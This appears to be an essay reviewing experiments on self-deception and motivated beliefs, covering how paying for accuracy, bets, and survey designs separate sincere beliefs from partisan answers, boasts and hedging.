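Here Z is how bad the shock or loss would be, q is the chance that it follows a threatening pattern, σ is how much the person suffers from dread, M is the prize for accuracy, and λ is the mental strain of distortion. If λ is much larger than M, a bigger prize will hardly affect the bias, but the bias should be proportional to Z. When the possible loss rose from 10 pence to £5, people reported more anxiety, but their bias increased by only 2.7 points, which could be chance. They did not appear to weigh the drawbacks or benefits of a little more distortion.

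These results also fit poorly with the self-signalling model, which predicts more accurate answers when accuracy pays more, however late people learn of the payment. Engelmann and colleagues propose instead that people can deceive themselves without difficulty up to a limit set by the evidence, but cannot go beyond it.

In a fifth experiment, 600 people faced the same possible payments, described to half of them as losses and to the other half as gains. The bias was about 14 points in the loss group, while the gain group leaned about 5 points towards pessimism. That pessimism was small and not significant among people who said they liked risk, so some of the gain group may have been hedging, as the cautious farmers could. Fear may also distort beliefs more than hope does, which could help explain why experiments like Mayraz's, in which people hope for a larger gain, have had mixed results.

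Because each person judged many patterns, these experiments can also measure bias in individuals. A person's bias in one half of the trials correlated at about 0.5 with their bias in the other half. In an earlier version of the paper, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2019) reported that 8 of the 60 people who faced shocks showed a statistically significant individual bias, based on 216 trials each. So one can sometimes identify a self-serving bias in a particular person, if the question is simple enough to ask hundreds of times, with the motive favoring different answers on different trials.

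### When money did make a difference

In one of the online tasks, people saw 100 red and blue dots for up to 40 seconds and had to say which colour was more common. They could find out by counting. The larger prize led the 38% who sometimes counted to gather more information, and it reduced their bias but not that of the 53% who never counted. The 9% who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no significant bias at either prize. People decided for themselves whether to count, so these groups may have differed in other ways.

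Money also affected memory. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, Zimmermann (2019) gave people an intelligence test, put them in groups of ten, and told each person whether they had ranked above or below each of three randomly chosen members of their group. Two people with the same rank could therefore get different news by luck. Immediately afterwards, both good and bad news had changed people's estimates of their own rank. When he asked other participants a month later, the good news still had its effect, but much of the effect of the bad news had gone. People also remembered the bad news less accurately.

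Zimmermann used payment in two ways. He told one group, right after the news, that in a month they would earn money for accurately estimating their rank. Bad news then affected their later estimates significantly more than it affected those of people who had no warning. He gave another group no warning, but a month later offered them a much larger payment for correctly recalling the news. They recalled the bad news better, so at least some of them had not lost the memory. If Dana has pushed Luis's honest dealings out of her mind in the same way, a large prize might bring them back even if it is offered late. But this second group reported only what they remembered, so the experiment doesn't show that their opinion of themselves changed too.

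### Why a higher price often changes nothing

| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | When people learned of it | Change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean characters (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec) | 2 cents an answer, plus a $40 bonus for classification or for guesses | After the first round, before the guesses | 6.6 points with the bonus for classification, 14.8 with the bonus for guesses |
| Wheat prices (Mayraz) | Up to £1, £2 or £5 | Before seeing the charts | No fall |
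| Football (Simmons and Massey) | $5 or $50 | Just before predicting | From about 26 to 21 points, not significant |
| Striped patterns (Engelmann and colleagues) | Low prizes of 5p to €1, high prizes of £8 to €20 | Before seeing the patterns | No significant change |
| Coloured dots (Engelmann and colleagues) | 5p or £10 | Before seeing the dots | Fell among people who sometimes counted |
| Estimated rank (Zimmermann) | Payment for an accurate estimate, with or without warning | Straight after the news, or a month later | Bad news kept more of its effect with a warning |
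| Remembered news (Zimmermann) | Ordinary or much larger payment for recall | A month after the news | Better recall of bad news with the larger payment |

Late notice may explain why the larger prize had no effect on the debaters, but it can't be the whole explanation. In the experiments by Mayraz and by Engelmann and colleagues, people knew about the prizes before they saw any evidence, and the bias still did not fall. Zimmermann's payment for recall worked even though it was announced a month after people saw the evidence. It is less clear whether the football fans had early or late notice, because they knew the prize before they made their prediction but had probably formed their opinion of the team long before.

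Timing seems to matter when a belief depends on what people keep in mind. Zimmermann paid both groups for accurate estimates but warned only one, so only the warning can explain the difference between them. It may have stopped people from suppressing the bad news or just prompted them to make a note of it.

**Ambiguity.** Bias was larger when the evidence was unclear. In the shock experiment, it was about 8 points for the patterns that were hardest to judge and about 2.5 points for the others. In Mayraz's experiment, the gap between farmers and bakers was £635 on the charts that students found most uncertain and £269 on the rest.

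Mayraz explains this with a simple model in which a wish multiplies the odds of an outcome by a fixed factor. The factor depends on how much better off the person would be if the outcome were true and on how optimistic she is, but not on what she would lose by being wrong. Dana's colleagues put the odds that Luis shared at 7 to 3, a 70% chance. If her wish to think badly of him divides those odds by 7/3, she will believe the chance is 50%. If the evidence had instead supported a 97% chance, the same wish would have left her at 93%, a distortion of 4 points rather than 20. In this model, a larger prize makes her more accurate only if it leads her to better evidence.

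Test scores earned with help are another kind of ambiguous evidence. *The Effect of Negative Feedback on Positive Beliefs in Self-Deception* describes an experiment on this that Zoe Chance and colleagues introduced in 2011. Some participants took a ten-question knowledge test with the answers printed at the bottom of the page, then overestimated how they would score on a 100-question test without answers. *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception* reports a later experiment with a similar design. People who had seen the answers overestimated their next score, and did so again after a second chance to cheat, while people who had never seen any answers did not overestimate theirs.

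These comparisons varied who saw the answers but kept the penalty for a wrong prediction the same, so they can't show how cheaters respond to higher stakes. They also don't rule out honest error, because someone who reads an answer may sincerely feel that she knew it all along, even if she has no wish to see herself as clever.

Uncertain feedback may also make lying and self-deception harder to tell apart. *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not*, a study of bodily signs of deception, including the skin's electrical activity, suggests that people unsure how well they had done either told a "partial lie" or partly convinced themselves. It acknowledges that both explanations are speculative.

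Ambiguity explains the size of the bias better than it explains the response to money. People were uncertain about the football game, the striped patterns and the dots, but only with the dots could they resolve the uncertainty by working harder. They couldn't look again at the striped patterns, which had vanished, or find out who would win a game that hadn't been played.

Two results suggest that larger prizes reduce bias mainly by prompting people to gather information, rather than by making them more honest. People needed no extra information to report the striped patterns they had just seen, so greater honesty should have reduced their bias. Larger prizes made them try harder, but they stayed just as biased. With the dots, the benefit appeared among those who gathered information. Some of the football fans may still have become more honest, which would fit the small drop in their bias.

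The recall experiment is the hardest to interpret in this respect. The larger payment may have made people search their memories, or it may have persuaded people who remembered the bad news to admit it. A disguised bet could help separate these explanations. Before anyone mentioned recall, participants could choose between a lottery with known odds and a prize that depended on their rank. If people who later failed to report the bad news had bet as though they remembered it, an accurate belief was guiding their choices, and the larger payment would only have changed what they were willing to say.

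## Paid surveys and choices outside the laboratory

Larger prizes left most of the laboratory biases in place, but small payments change how Americans answer factual questions about politics. Supporters of the president's party tend to describe the economy more favourably than opponents do, even on matters of record. Unemployment fell during Ronald Reagan's presidency. In a 1988 survey, more than 80% of strong Republicans said so, compared with about 30% of strong Democrats. Some of the Democrats who didn't say so may have believed that unemployment hadn't fallen, while others may have known that it had but not wanted to give Reagan the credit. Survey researchers use the term "expressive responding" for misreporting a belief to show which side one is on.

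### Paying for correct answers

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, used two nationally representative surveys, from 2004 and 2008, to measure how common such answers are. Each survey had five questions about matters such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of people without health insurance. Randomly chosen respondents earned $1 for each correct answer in 2004 and $2 in 2008.

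The researchers measured bias as the percentage of answers that erred in favour of the respondent's party minus the percentage that erred against it. Without payment, these figures were 39.6% and 28.1%, a bias of 11.5 points. Payment reduced the bias to 6.1 points, though the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is wide, running from less than 1 point to more than 10. But Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, found a similar effect with different questions and samples. In their experiments, paying for correct answers closed slightly more than half of the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers.

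The 2008 survey gives a reason to doubt that partisans know the truth and hide it until somebody pays them. A third group of respondents earned nothing for accuracy, but read a message saying that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accurate answers would help the researchers.

| 2008 survey | Errors favouring own party | Correct answers | Errors against own party | Bias in points |
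|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% | 9.9 |
| Message asking for accuracy | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% | 3.4 |
| $2 per correct answer | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 3.8 |

The message reduced bias as much as the money did, yet people who read it gave hardly any more correct answers. They made fewer errors that favoured their own party and more that counted against it. If they had been hiding accurate beliefs, the share of correct answers should have gone up. Prior and colleagues suggest that some people notice loyalty influencing their guess and overcorrect.

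Money may have done a little more. Across both surveys, it raised the share of correct answers from 32.3% to 36.5%, so some of the people who earned it must have known the answer or been able to work it out. They probably weren't just looking things up, because they had only about a minute per question and the result held when the researchers excluded the slowest answers. The two incentives reduced bias only among respondents who knew a fair amount about politics, who are the most likely to have an accurate answer to hide.

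### Paying people to admit that they don't know

Paying survey respondents for correct answers gives them no reason to drop a partisan answer if they have no idea which answer is right. For example, a Democrat in 2008 who doesn't know the unemployment rate might have to choose from four figures, the highest of which would make a Republican president look worst. As far as she knows, each figure is equally likely to be correct, so she loses no expected payment by choosing the highest.

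Suppose a correct answer earns $1 and "don't know" earns 30 cents. A respondent whose partisan guess earns 25 cents on average loses 5 cents by giving it instead of saying "don't know." Someone who knows the true rate would still earn the most by giving it, and would already have given it when only correct answers paid. If the gap between the parties shrinks further once "don't know" pays, the extra reduction must come mostly from people who were guessing.

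In Bullock and colleagues' second experiment, paying for correct answers reduced the partisan gap in answers by about 60%, and paying for "don't know" as well reduced it by about 80%. They conclude that Americans know little about politics but often recognise that they don't know. Prior and colleagues offered no "don't know" option and encouraged guessing, which probably increased the number of partisan guesses in their surveys.

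A partisan guess, like the convenient guesses of Samad's non-donors, is not a lie, because the person making it doesn't know that it is false. So when payment narrows the gap, respondents have not necessarily revealed an accurate belief. Often they were hiding only that they didn't know the answer.

Paying for "don't know" can also hide real beliefs. Suppose someone thinks the partisan answer has a 40% chance of being right and every other answer is less likely. Her belief in the partisan answer is weak but sincere, yet if she dislikes risk, she may still take the certain 30 cents for "don't know". The remaining 20% of the gap therefore doesn't reliably measure how much partisans sincerely disagree.

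Paying people for accuracy also narrows partisan gaps in forecasts. In an experiment on expected inflation, it removed about 70% of the gap between the parties.

### Bets on a stolen election

Paying for correct answers works badly when people disagree about who decides what is correct. Someone who thinks that fraud cost Donald Trump the 2020 election probably expects researchers to disagree. If the researchers offer her a dollar for the right answer, she may give the answer she thinks they want without changing her mind.

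Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, avoided this problem by offering bets on future events. After the election, Trump and his allies predicted that evidence of fraud would keep him in office. In late November 2020, Graham and Yair asked about 930 Republicans who would be president on January 21, and 26.6% said Trump. Each person then chose a ticket for a $100 prize draw that would pay out only if the person named on the ticket was president that day. This time 20.9% chose Trump. So about a fifth of those who had predicted that he would stay in office seem either not to have thought it the more likely outcome or to have reconsidered once money was involved.

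By the following summer, a rumour was going round that Trump would return to office by the end of August. Graham and Yair randomly assigned people either to make an unpaid prediction or to bet for a ticket in a $500 draw. Among Republicans, 14.9% of the first group predicted his return and 14.5% of the second group bet on it. When the first group was then offered the bet, 13.8% bet on his return. Graham and Yair conclude that more than 90% of those who predicted his return were sincere.

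The bets are weaker evidence than that figure implies, for three reasons:

- The money was trivial. If each draw had one winner, a ticket for the right outcome was worth about 10 cents.
- Some of the answers were probably careless. Among Democrats, who had no obvious reason to cheer for Trump, 7.6% predicted his return and 8.3% bet on it. If careless answers were as common among Republicans, they would account for about half of the Republican figure, and payment may not change an answer that someone gives without reading the question.
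- Few people who believed in the fraud also believed in the return. In the same survey, 55% of Republicans agreed that Joe Biden had won only because of fraud, nearly four times as many as expected Trump back by September. The bets say little about the rest.

Graham and Yair also asked about the fraud itself in ways meant to make lying less attractive. They asked some respondents to set aside their feelings and report what they believed. They let others first express a related opinion, such as that electing Biden had been the wrong decision, in case people were using the fraud question to say that. They also ran a list experiment, in which people hide their individual answers by saying only how many statements on a list they agree with. Half of those given a list see one extra statement, and the difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share who agree with it. By this method,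 52.7% of Republicans agreed that Biden had won only through fraud, compared with 55.0% when asked directly.

None of these changes had a significant effect on Republicans' answers. The list experiment alone could have missed a difference of 10 points, but the other tests were more precise and gave the same result. The published version, *Expressive Responding and Belief in 2020 Election Fraud* (2024), adds a third appeal for honesty and also concludes that nearly everyone who endorses the claim genuinely believes it.

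The Republicans who endorsed the claim differed in how certain they were. About half said fraud was "definitely" the reason Biden won, and the other half said "probably." Those who had said "definitely" mostly remained certain when Graham and Yair asked again in a second survey, averaging 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means definitely fraud. People who had been equally certain of Trump's earlier claim that millions had voted illegally in 2016 averaged only 0.64 when asked again.

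The claim about 2020 seems to be unusual in that payment changed little. Graham says in his brief *Trump's Big Lie* that on most issues polls exaggerate how many Americans believe misinformation, because people express loyalty or guess. But Graham and Yair cite another case, an experiment from March 2020 in which payment did not reduce the difference between Democrats' and Republicans' predictions of the number of Covid-19 cases in April.

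Even people who sincerely believed the fraud claim were not necessarily deceiving themselves. Many Republicans heard it from politicians and broadcasters they trusted, and could have accepted it without wanting it to be true. To separate the effect of that trust from the effect of wanting the claim to be true, researchers would need people who had heard the same sources but did not care who won, and such people would be very hard to find.

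### A prophecy with a date

Followers of the American radio preacher Harold Camping expected the end of the world to begin on May 21, 2011. The prophecy had a fixed date and left no room for later argument about whether it had come true. In *The economics of faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016) offered followers a choice between money before that date and more money after it. The economists believe theirs was the first study to use money to measure religious beliefs.

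Followers could take $5 straight away or a larger sum, up to $500, a few weeks later. Nearly all preferred the $5, however large the later payment. If someone thinks there is a chance p that she will be around to spend the money, and is not impatient, she should wait for $500 whenever

p × 500 > 5,

which means whenever p is above 1%. By that reasoning, the followers gave the world less than a 1% chance of carrying on as normal.

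The followers might instead have been impatient, or have doubted that the researchers would pay. To check, Augenblick and colleagues made the same offer to Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ to return but had not set a date. The Adventists needed only slightly more than $5 to agree to wait. So impatience and distrust don't explain the followers' choices, unless the followers were much more impatient and distrustful than the Adventists.

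This is one of the clearest cases of a false belief guiding action. People who said the world was about to end gave up a hundred times as much money as they took. If they had privately expected life to go on as usual in June, lying would have cost them a great deal of money.

It is less clear that the followers had no accurate belief alongside the false one. They almost certainly saw the connection between the offer and the prophecy, so taking the later payment would have meant admitting doubt to themselves as well as to the researcher. In the self-signalling model, avoiding that admission could matter more than the money, because someone who thinks her salvation depends on her faith has a lot to lose by discovering that she lacks it. Choices less obviously connected to the prophecy, such as whether a follower renewed her car insurance for another year, would be a better test.

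Augenblick and colleagues' own model follows Pascal's wager in treating faith as something people demand. Pascal argued that if believing in God might bring an infinite reward, it is worth believing whatever finite sacrifice that requires. In the trade-off model, this amounts to making the benefit of a distortion, a, so large that no sum a researcher could offer would noticeably reduce the distortion. A belief that doesn't respond to $500 could therefore be one that its holder badly wants to keep, but it could also be an honest error, since a follower who simply trusted Camping's calculations would have made the same choice.

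### Living as if healthy

People at risk of Huntington disease have a much more obvious reason to deceive themselves. The disease gradually destroys control over movement and impairs thinking. Symptoms usually begin between 30 and 50, and death follows about 20 years later. Anyone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene expansion that causes it. A blood test can show for certain whether they have it, but there is no cure, and fewer than one in ten people at risk take the test before they have symptoms.

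Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, used records of 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who were at risk for Huntington's disease and had not taken the genetic test when the study began. From 1999 to 2010, participants came in about every nine months. At each visit they rated their chance of carrying the gene expansion from 0 to 100. A clinician then examined their movements and recorded a level of confidence that these were signs of the disease.

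Untested people whose signs made the clinician at least 99% confident estimated their chance of carrying the expansion at 52% on average. Eleven percent of them said they had no chance of carrying it.

People who were unsure whether they carried the expansion also made optimistic choices. After adjusting for differences such as age, Oster and colleagues found that people who knew they carried it were more than twice as likely to have retired as people who knew they did not. Those who were unsure retired at the same rate as people who knew they did not carry it, even when their symptoms indicated a risk of 90% or more. Their 2011 working paper describes the same pattern in decisions about having children and saving money.

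Oster and colleagues explain this with Brunnermeier and Parker's model. An untested person can enjoy believing that she is probably healthy, but she then plans for a long life she may not have. A positive test would end that belief, so she may refuse even a free test. If her chance of having the disease is p, and she loses L by planning as if healthy when she has it, her expected loss is p × L. Worse symptoms raise p and therefore the expected loss, which fits the finding that people with more signs of the disease were more likely to get tested.

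A later correction makes the beliefs fit Brunnermeier and Parker's model less well. In that model, a little optimism should be worth having at any level of risk. The original article's graph of people's estimates against their actual risk appeared to show too much optimism at every level of symptoms, but the line for actual risk was wrong, partly because of an error and partly because good data were not yet available. In the corrected graph, people with few symptoms judge their risk about right, and only those with more advanced symptoms are too optimistic.

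The corrected pattern is also hard to explain with Mayraz's idea that a wish multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. A wish that turned a 99% risk into 52% would have to divide the odds by about 90. The same wish would lead a person with a 50% risk to put it at about 1%, but people with few symptoms did not give estimates that low.

Huntington disease can damage a person's ability to notice her own symptoms, which may explain the gap between a participant's estimate and the clinician's. *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease* examines this impairment and discusses Oster and colleagues' results. Part of the gap may also be honest error, because participants never learned what the clinician had concluded, and an untrained person could easily put a small involuntary movement down to tiredness.

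The retirement figures also allow more than one reading. People who say 52% but keep working as though their risk were zero appear to act on a *more* optimistic belief than the one they state, the opposite of a hidden accurate belief. But retiring is largely a yes-or-no choice, so they may be acting on the belief they state. If it makes sense to retire early only when the risk is above 95%, people who put their risk at 5%, 50% and 90% will all keep working. They also have a reason to wait, because they can retire later if they turn out to be ill but may find it hard to return to a career they have left. Those who knew they had the expansion may also have been sicker, since many people take the test to confirm what their symptoms already suggest.

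Fear probably plays some part. Many participants with clear signs of the disease gave themselves at least even odds of being healthy and planned accordingly, and some must have had enough information to know otherwise. Clinicians' examinations exposed this optimism. Comparing the participants' statements with their major choices would not have done so, because both leaned towards good health.

### Investors who barely follow their own forecasts

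In the third kind of case, people's statements and actions differ widely, but there is little reason to call this self-deception. For *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (2021), Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues repeatedly surveyed wealthy clients of the American investment company Vanguard about the stock market returns they expected. They then matched the answers to Vanguard's records of what each client owned and how often they traded and logged in.

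Investors who expected higher returns from stocks held more of them, but only slightly. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary *How Strongly Do Expectations about Returns Affect Portfolio Choice?* (2019), the share of an investor's portfolio held in stocks rises by about 0.7 percentage points for each extra percentage point of expected return.

A standard textbook formula for the best share to hold in stocks shows how small this is:

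share in stocks = (expected return − safe return) / (γ × σ²),

where γ measures how much the investor dislikes risk and σ is how much she expects returns to vary. With typical values of 4 for γ and 20% for σ, the bottom of the fraction is 0.16. Each extra percentage point of expected return should then raise the share in stocks by 6.25 points, about nine times the observed figure.

Suppose a researcher used this formula to infer what an investor really believes. The investor says she now expects stocks to return 10% this year, up from 5%, and raises the share of her portfolio in stocks by 3.5 percentage points. The formula implies that her expected return rose by only about half a percentage point. The researcher might conclude that she doesn't believe her own forecast, or that she is torn between optimism and a more cautious hidden view.

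Neither conclusion is very plausible. A forecast of 10% doesn't flatter her or excuse anything she has done, and she has no obvious reason to lie about it in a survey. Her answers also don't look like noise, since Giglio and colleagues found that optimists tended to stay optimistic and pessimists pessimistic, and that people who expected lower returns also saw a greater chance of a rare disaster.

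Many investors seem to believe their forecasts but do little about them, because they rarely look at their accounts, aren't sure enough to act, or have some other ordinary reason to leave things alone. In the trading records, changes in investors' forecasts did not predict when the investors would trade. But when they did trade, their forecasts affected both whether they bought or sold and how much. The 2020 revision of Giglio and colleagues' working paper also reports that the link between forecasts and portfolios varied with wealth, attention, confidence and how often people traded.

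## What bets measure besides belief

The Vanguard investors' choices barely followed their forecasts, although the investors had no obvious reason to deceive anyone. Researchers can infer a belief from a choice only if they know what the person wants. The matching-probability method assumes that the person wants the prize and doesn't care how she wins it. Several experiments have tested assumptions like this one. These assumptions often fail, which can create a gap between what someone says and how she bets, or hide one.

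### Betting on oneself

Suppose a student thinks she has a 50% chance of finishing in the top half on a quiz. She may still choose to bet on her quiz result over a lottery with a 55% chance of the same prize, because she would rather win through her own performance than by luck. Psychologists call this a preference for control. The matching-probability method would make her look overconfident.

*Belief elicitation when more than money matters* (Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli, 2022) measured this preference in 610 students in Amsterdam and Munich. The students tried to memorise ten strings of numbers and learned how many they had got right. They then saw three sample questions from a logic quiz, reported their chance of finishing in the top half, and took the quiz.

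A computer drew a random number x between 0 and 100. If x was no higher than a student's report, she bet on the quiz: finishing in the top half won her a ticket with a 30% chance of paying 20 euros. If x was higher than her report, what happened depended on her group:

- In the standard version, she had an x% chance of winning the same ticket by luck alone.
- In the corrected version, she had an x% chance of winning a ticket, but only if she had also got a randomly chosen string right in the memory task. To make up for this, her ticket was more likely to pay. For someone who had got 60% of the strings right, it paid half the time, and 60% × 50% = 30%.

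The two versions offer the same chances of winning money, so students who care only about money should give the same reports in both. But in the corrected version a student bets on her own performance whatever she reports, so she can't get more control by exaggerating. (Benoît and colleagues left out 74 students who had got fewer than three strings right, because even a ticket that always paid would not have made up the difference.)

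The average report was 64.2% in the standard version and 54.5% in the corrected one. Accurate beliefs should average 50%, so the standard version shows 14.2 points of apparent overconfidence. At least 9.7 of those points, or 68%, came from motives other than money.

To estimate the control motive itself, let π be a student's belief. Let C be the extra value she gets from winning through her own performance, as a fraction of what the money is worth to her, and let N be how much she exaggerates to look or feel good. Her best report in the standard version is

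π(1 + C) + N,

and in the corrected version it is

π + N/(1 + C).

The first, 64.2, is 1 + C times the second, 54.5, so C is about 18%. A student who believes her chance is 50% and has no other reason to exaggerate will therefore report 59%, which costs her only about 2 cents on average. The 68% is a minimum because students can still exaggerate in the corrected version to look good.

Reports in the corrected version were lower across the whole range. The corrected version is also harder to understand, but if confusion had made people drift towards 50%, low reports would have risen while high ones fell.

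The size of the effect is less certain. In a 2019 draft, Benoît and colleagues reported the two figures as 7% and 27%. They later discarded a run with 313 students that had shown smaller effects, because a programming mistake had given students wrong or incomplete information about their performance.

The same 610 students also predicted whether they would answer five other questions correctly. In the main sample, they gave themselves an average chance of 54.2% in the standard version and 51.5% in the corrected one, but got only 42.9% right. The correction removed only about a quarter of the apparent overconfidence, and the difference was marginally significant. The 68% figure is therefore not a general estimate of how much apparent overconfidence has other causes.

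A preference for control makes people bet more on their own ability than their beliefs alone would lead them to. If someone boasts about her chances, this preference brings her bet closer to her claim and hides part of the exaggeration. If she modestly puts her chances at 50%, the higher bet makes her look secretly confident.

Schwardmann and van der Weele used the standard method in Munich. If the 18% markup applied there, the control group's average of 57.8% would fall to 49%, and its overconfidence would disappear. The contestants' average would fall from 62.0% to 52.7%. The difference between the groups would shrink only from 4.2 points to 3.6, so their evidence that the prospect of persuading someone changes beliefs would largely hold. That conclusion assumes that expecting an interview doesn't make people more eager to bet on themselves.

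### Betting on what one knows

Dana would be betting on Luis's conduct and on her own judgement of him, a colleague she knows well. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, found that people prefer to bet on subjects where they feel competent, even when they think another bet is just as likely to win.

One experiment used 23 students who knew a lot about politics and little about football, or the reverse. The students predicted 40 election results and football games and gave a probability for each. They then ranked sets of three bets that, by their own estimates, had equal chances of winning: one on their strong subject, one on their weak subject and one on a lottery. They put their strong subject first 56% of the time, and the lottery came second on average. This cost them money, because their predictions on the strong subject were right only 60% of the time, while the lotteries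 would have won 69% of the time.

Another experiment shows that beliefs alone can't explain this preference. Heath and Tversky asked 68 Stanford students to price bets that paid $15 if a statement was true. Some priced a bet that more than 85% of Stanford's undergraduates received campus housing, and others priced the opposite bet. The median prices were $7.50 and $10, which imply chances of 50% and 67%, adding up to 117%. For a similar pair of bets about the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, the prices were $3 and $7, implying chances that add up to only 67%. The students seem to have liked betting on Stanford whichever side they were on. Across all twelve pairs of topics, their prices were nearly 20% higher for bets on the more familiar topic.

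Heath and Tversky explain this by credit and blame. A bettor who knows the subject can take credit for winning and blame a loss on bad luck, while one who doesn't know it gets little credit for a lucky guess and looks ignorant if she loses.

This could affect Dana's bet in either direction. Knowing Luis well should make her more willing to bet on him. But the bet is about something he did last month, which the manager knows and she doesn't, and that could make her less willing. When Heath and Tversky offered 184 people a bet on a randomly chosen share price, 67% preferred to guess whether it would rise or fall tomorrow rather than whether it had risen or fallen yesterday.

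### Known and unknown odds

A dislike of unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion, may have lowered the bets in Samad's experiment. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, one box holds 50 red and 50 green balls, and another holds 100 red and green balls in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on the first box, whichever colour they have to bet on. They can't think both colours are less likely in the second box, so their choices must reflect something besides belief.

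In the matching-probability method, ambiguity aversion makes an event look less likely than the person believes it is. Dana's bet implied a 50% chance that Luis shared, but she may believe the chance is higher, in which case the gap between her statement and her belief is larger than it looks. When someone boasts about her own ability, ambiguity aversion lowers her bet below her belief, so the bet falls below her statement even if the statement is sincere.

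One remedy is to have people bet on both sides. Suppose Dana switches to the lottery at a 50% chance of winning when betting that Luis shared, and at 40% when betting that he kept the money. The two add up to 90%, 10 points short of 100%. If ambiguity aversion lowered both bets equally, it lowered each by 5 points, so her belief that he shared is 55%, 25 points above the 30% she stated.

Betting on both sides doesn't correct for the control motive, as a second experiment by Benoît and colleagues shows. Some students bet on having finished in the top half of a quiz and others on having finished in the bottom half. Their bets implied average chances of 66.6% and 32.0%, which add up to almost 100%. Benoît and colleagues conclude that people dislike being paid for failure about as much as they like being paid for success. If so, the control motive raised one figure and lowered the other by the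 same amount, leaving the total unchanged. (These results would also fit people having no control motive at all, so the conclusion depends on the first experiment.)

Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, found that ambiguity aversion seemed to disappear when people judged an uncertain bet without a clearer one beside it. The matching-probability method always compares the uncertain bet with known odds, so it may produce some of the aversion that distorts its results. Another possible remedy is to ask people for a cash price for the uncertain bet alone, but their attitude to risk would then affect the answer.

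### Voting for a test or a lottery

Hoelzl and Rustichini (2005), in *Overconfident*, compared choices about imagined money with choices about real money. People voted on how their group would win a bonus: either the top half in a vocabulary test would get it, or each person would have a 50% chance by rolling a die. Anyone who only wants the bonus should vote for the test if she thinks she has a better than even chance of finishing in the top half. Econlib (2005) gives the percentages who voted for the test:

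| | Imagined bonus | Real bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 63% | 64% |
| Hard test | 56% | 39% |

With the hard test, most people bet on themselves rather than on a die when the bonus was imaginary, but only a minority did when it was real. Real money did not make people more modest about the easy test, which counts against the explanation that they had been boasting when the bonus was imaginary. Ambiguity aversion is another possible explanation, because people know the odds of a die but not how well others will do on a hard test.

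Protte (2025), in *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance*, ran the version with a hard test and real money again online, and 71% of 272 people voted for the test. The new test was probably easier, so this doesn't refute the original result. People answered an average of 12.8 of 20 questions correctly, compared with about 7 on the original hard test.

Protte also asked people to explain their votes. Among those who chose the test, 26% said rewards should be based on merit and 17% wanted the result to depend on themselves. Among those who chose the lottery, 22% wanted everyone to have an equal chance. Of the 98 people who expected to score no better than the group average, 40 still voted for the test. Unpaid measures of risk and ambiguity aversion did not differ significantly between the two groups of voters. This counts somewhat against ambiguity aversion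 as the explanation, at least in this version.

Even if everyone voted purely on their chances, a majority for the test would not prove overconfidence. Protte cites an argument by Benoît and Dubra that rational people can produce such results. For example, suppose that in a group of 100, 60 people correctly think they have a 70% chance of finishing in the top half, and the other 40 correctly put theirs at 20%. On average, 42 of the 60 and 8 of the 40 will finish there, which adds up to the required 50. The 60 will vote for the test even though none of them is overconfident.

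### Risk, hedging and consistency

Risk aversion pulls reports under the quadratic rule towards 50%, so it can make an extreme but sincere statement look exaggerated. Bruhin, Santos-Pinto and Staubli (2018), in *How Do Beliefs about Skill Affect Risky Decisions?*, allow for this by measuring attitudes to risk separately. Their participants took a reasoning test and then put a cash value on two kinds of gamble. In one, the chance of winning was known, and in the other it depended on how they ranked in the test. If someone values both a known 60% chance and the gamble on her rank at 12 francs, and the prizes are the same, she seems to believe her rank gives her a 60% chance of winning.

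These inferred beliefs correlated at only 0.46 with the beliefs people stated for payment under the quadratic rule. Bruhin and colleagues also report that the inferred beliefs better predicted how people valued the gambles, but this is unsurprising because the beliefs were inferred from those same valuations. Their method also assumes that people treat gambles on skill and on luck alike, which would be false if people prefer to have control.

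People who already have a financial stake in an event can hedge by betting on the outcome that would cost them money, as Mayraz's farmers could. *Belief Elicitation in Experiments* (Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment designed to remove the opportunity to hedge and test how much it matters. In the published version, Blanco and colleagues conclude that hedging is a minor problem unless the opportunity is very prominent. When the opportunity was obvious and the incentive was strong, many people hedged, and some changed their own choices because they expected others to hedge. The usual remedy is to pay for either the prediction or the other decision, chosen at random, so that people can't use one to insure the other.

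People's wish to appear consistent narrows the gap between what they say and how they bet, as Andreoni and Sanchez pointed out. To reduce this effect, researchers can disguise the bet, or ask some people only for a statement and others only for a bet, as Graham and Yair did with predictions about Trump. Using separate groups shows the average gap but not any one person's.

### Mismatches that nobody has a motive for

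People's choices often don't fit their stated beliefs, even when those beliefs don't flatter or excuse them. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had people play 14 two-player games, in which each player had three possible moves, and say how likely they thought each of their opponent's moves was. In almost half of the games, players did not choose the move that would pay best if their stated beliefs were right. Someone choosing at random would miss that move about two-thirds of the time.

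Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found that players' statements showed deeper strategic thinking than their moves, so a choice with real consequences is not always better thought out than a statement. Careless mistakes don't fully explain the difference, because the researchers allowed for them in a statistical model and still rejected the hypothesis that moves and statements came from the same beliefs. Perhaps being asked about an opponent makes people consider her point of view, which they neglect when choosing a move.

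Random error can also create a gap that looks like self-deception. Suppose statements and bets vary equally from person to person and have a correlation of 0.46, as in Bruhin and colleagues' experiment. People who state a chance 20 points below the average will bet, on average, only about 9 points below it. A researcher who selects these people for their pessimism will find an 11-point gap even if none of them has anything to excuse. Asking several times and averaging the answers reduces this problem.

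The table shows how each influence affects the gap and how researchers can deal with it.

| Influence | Effect on the gap between statement and bet | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for control | Hides boasts about one's own ability; makes modest people look secretly confident | Make both options depend on the person's performance |
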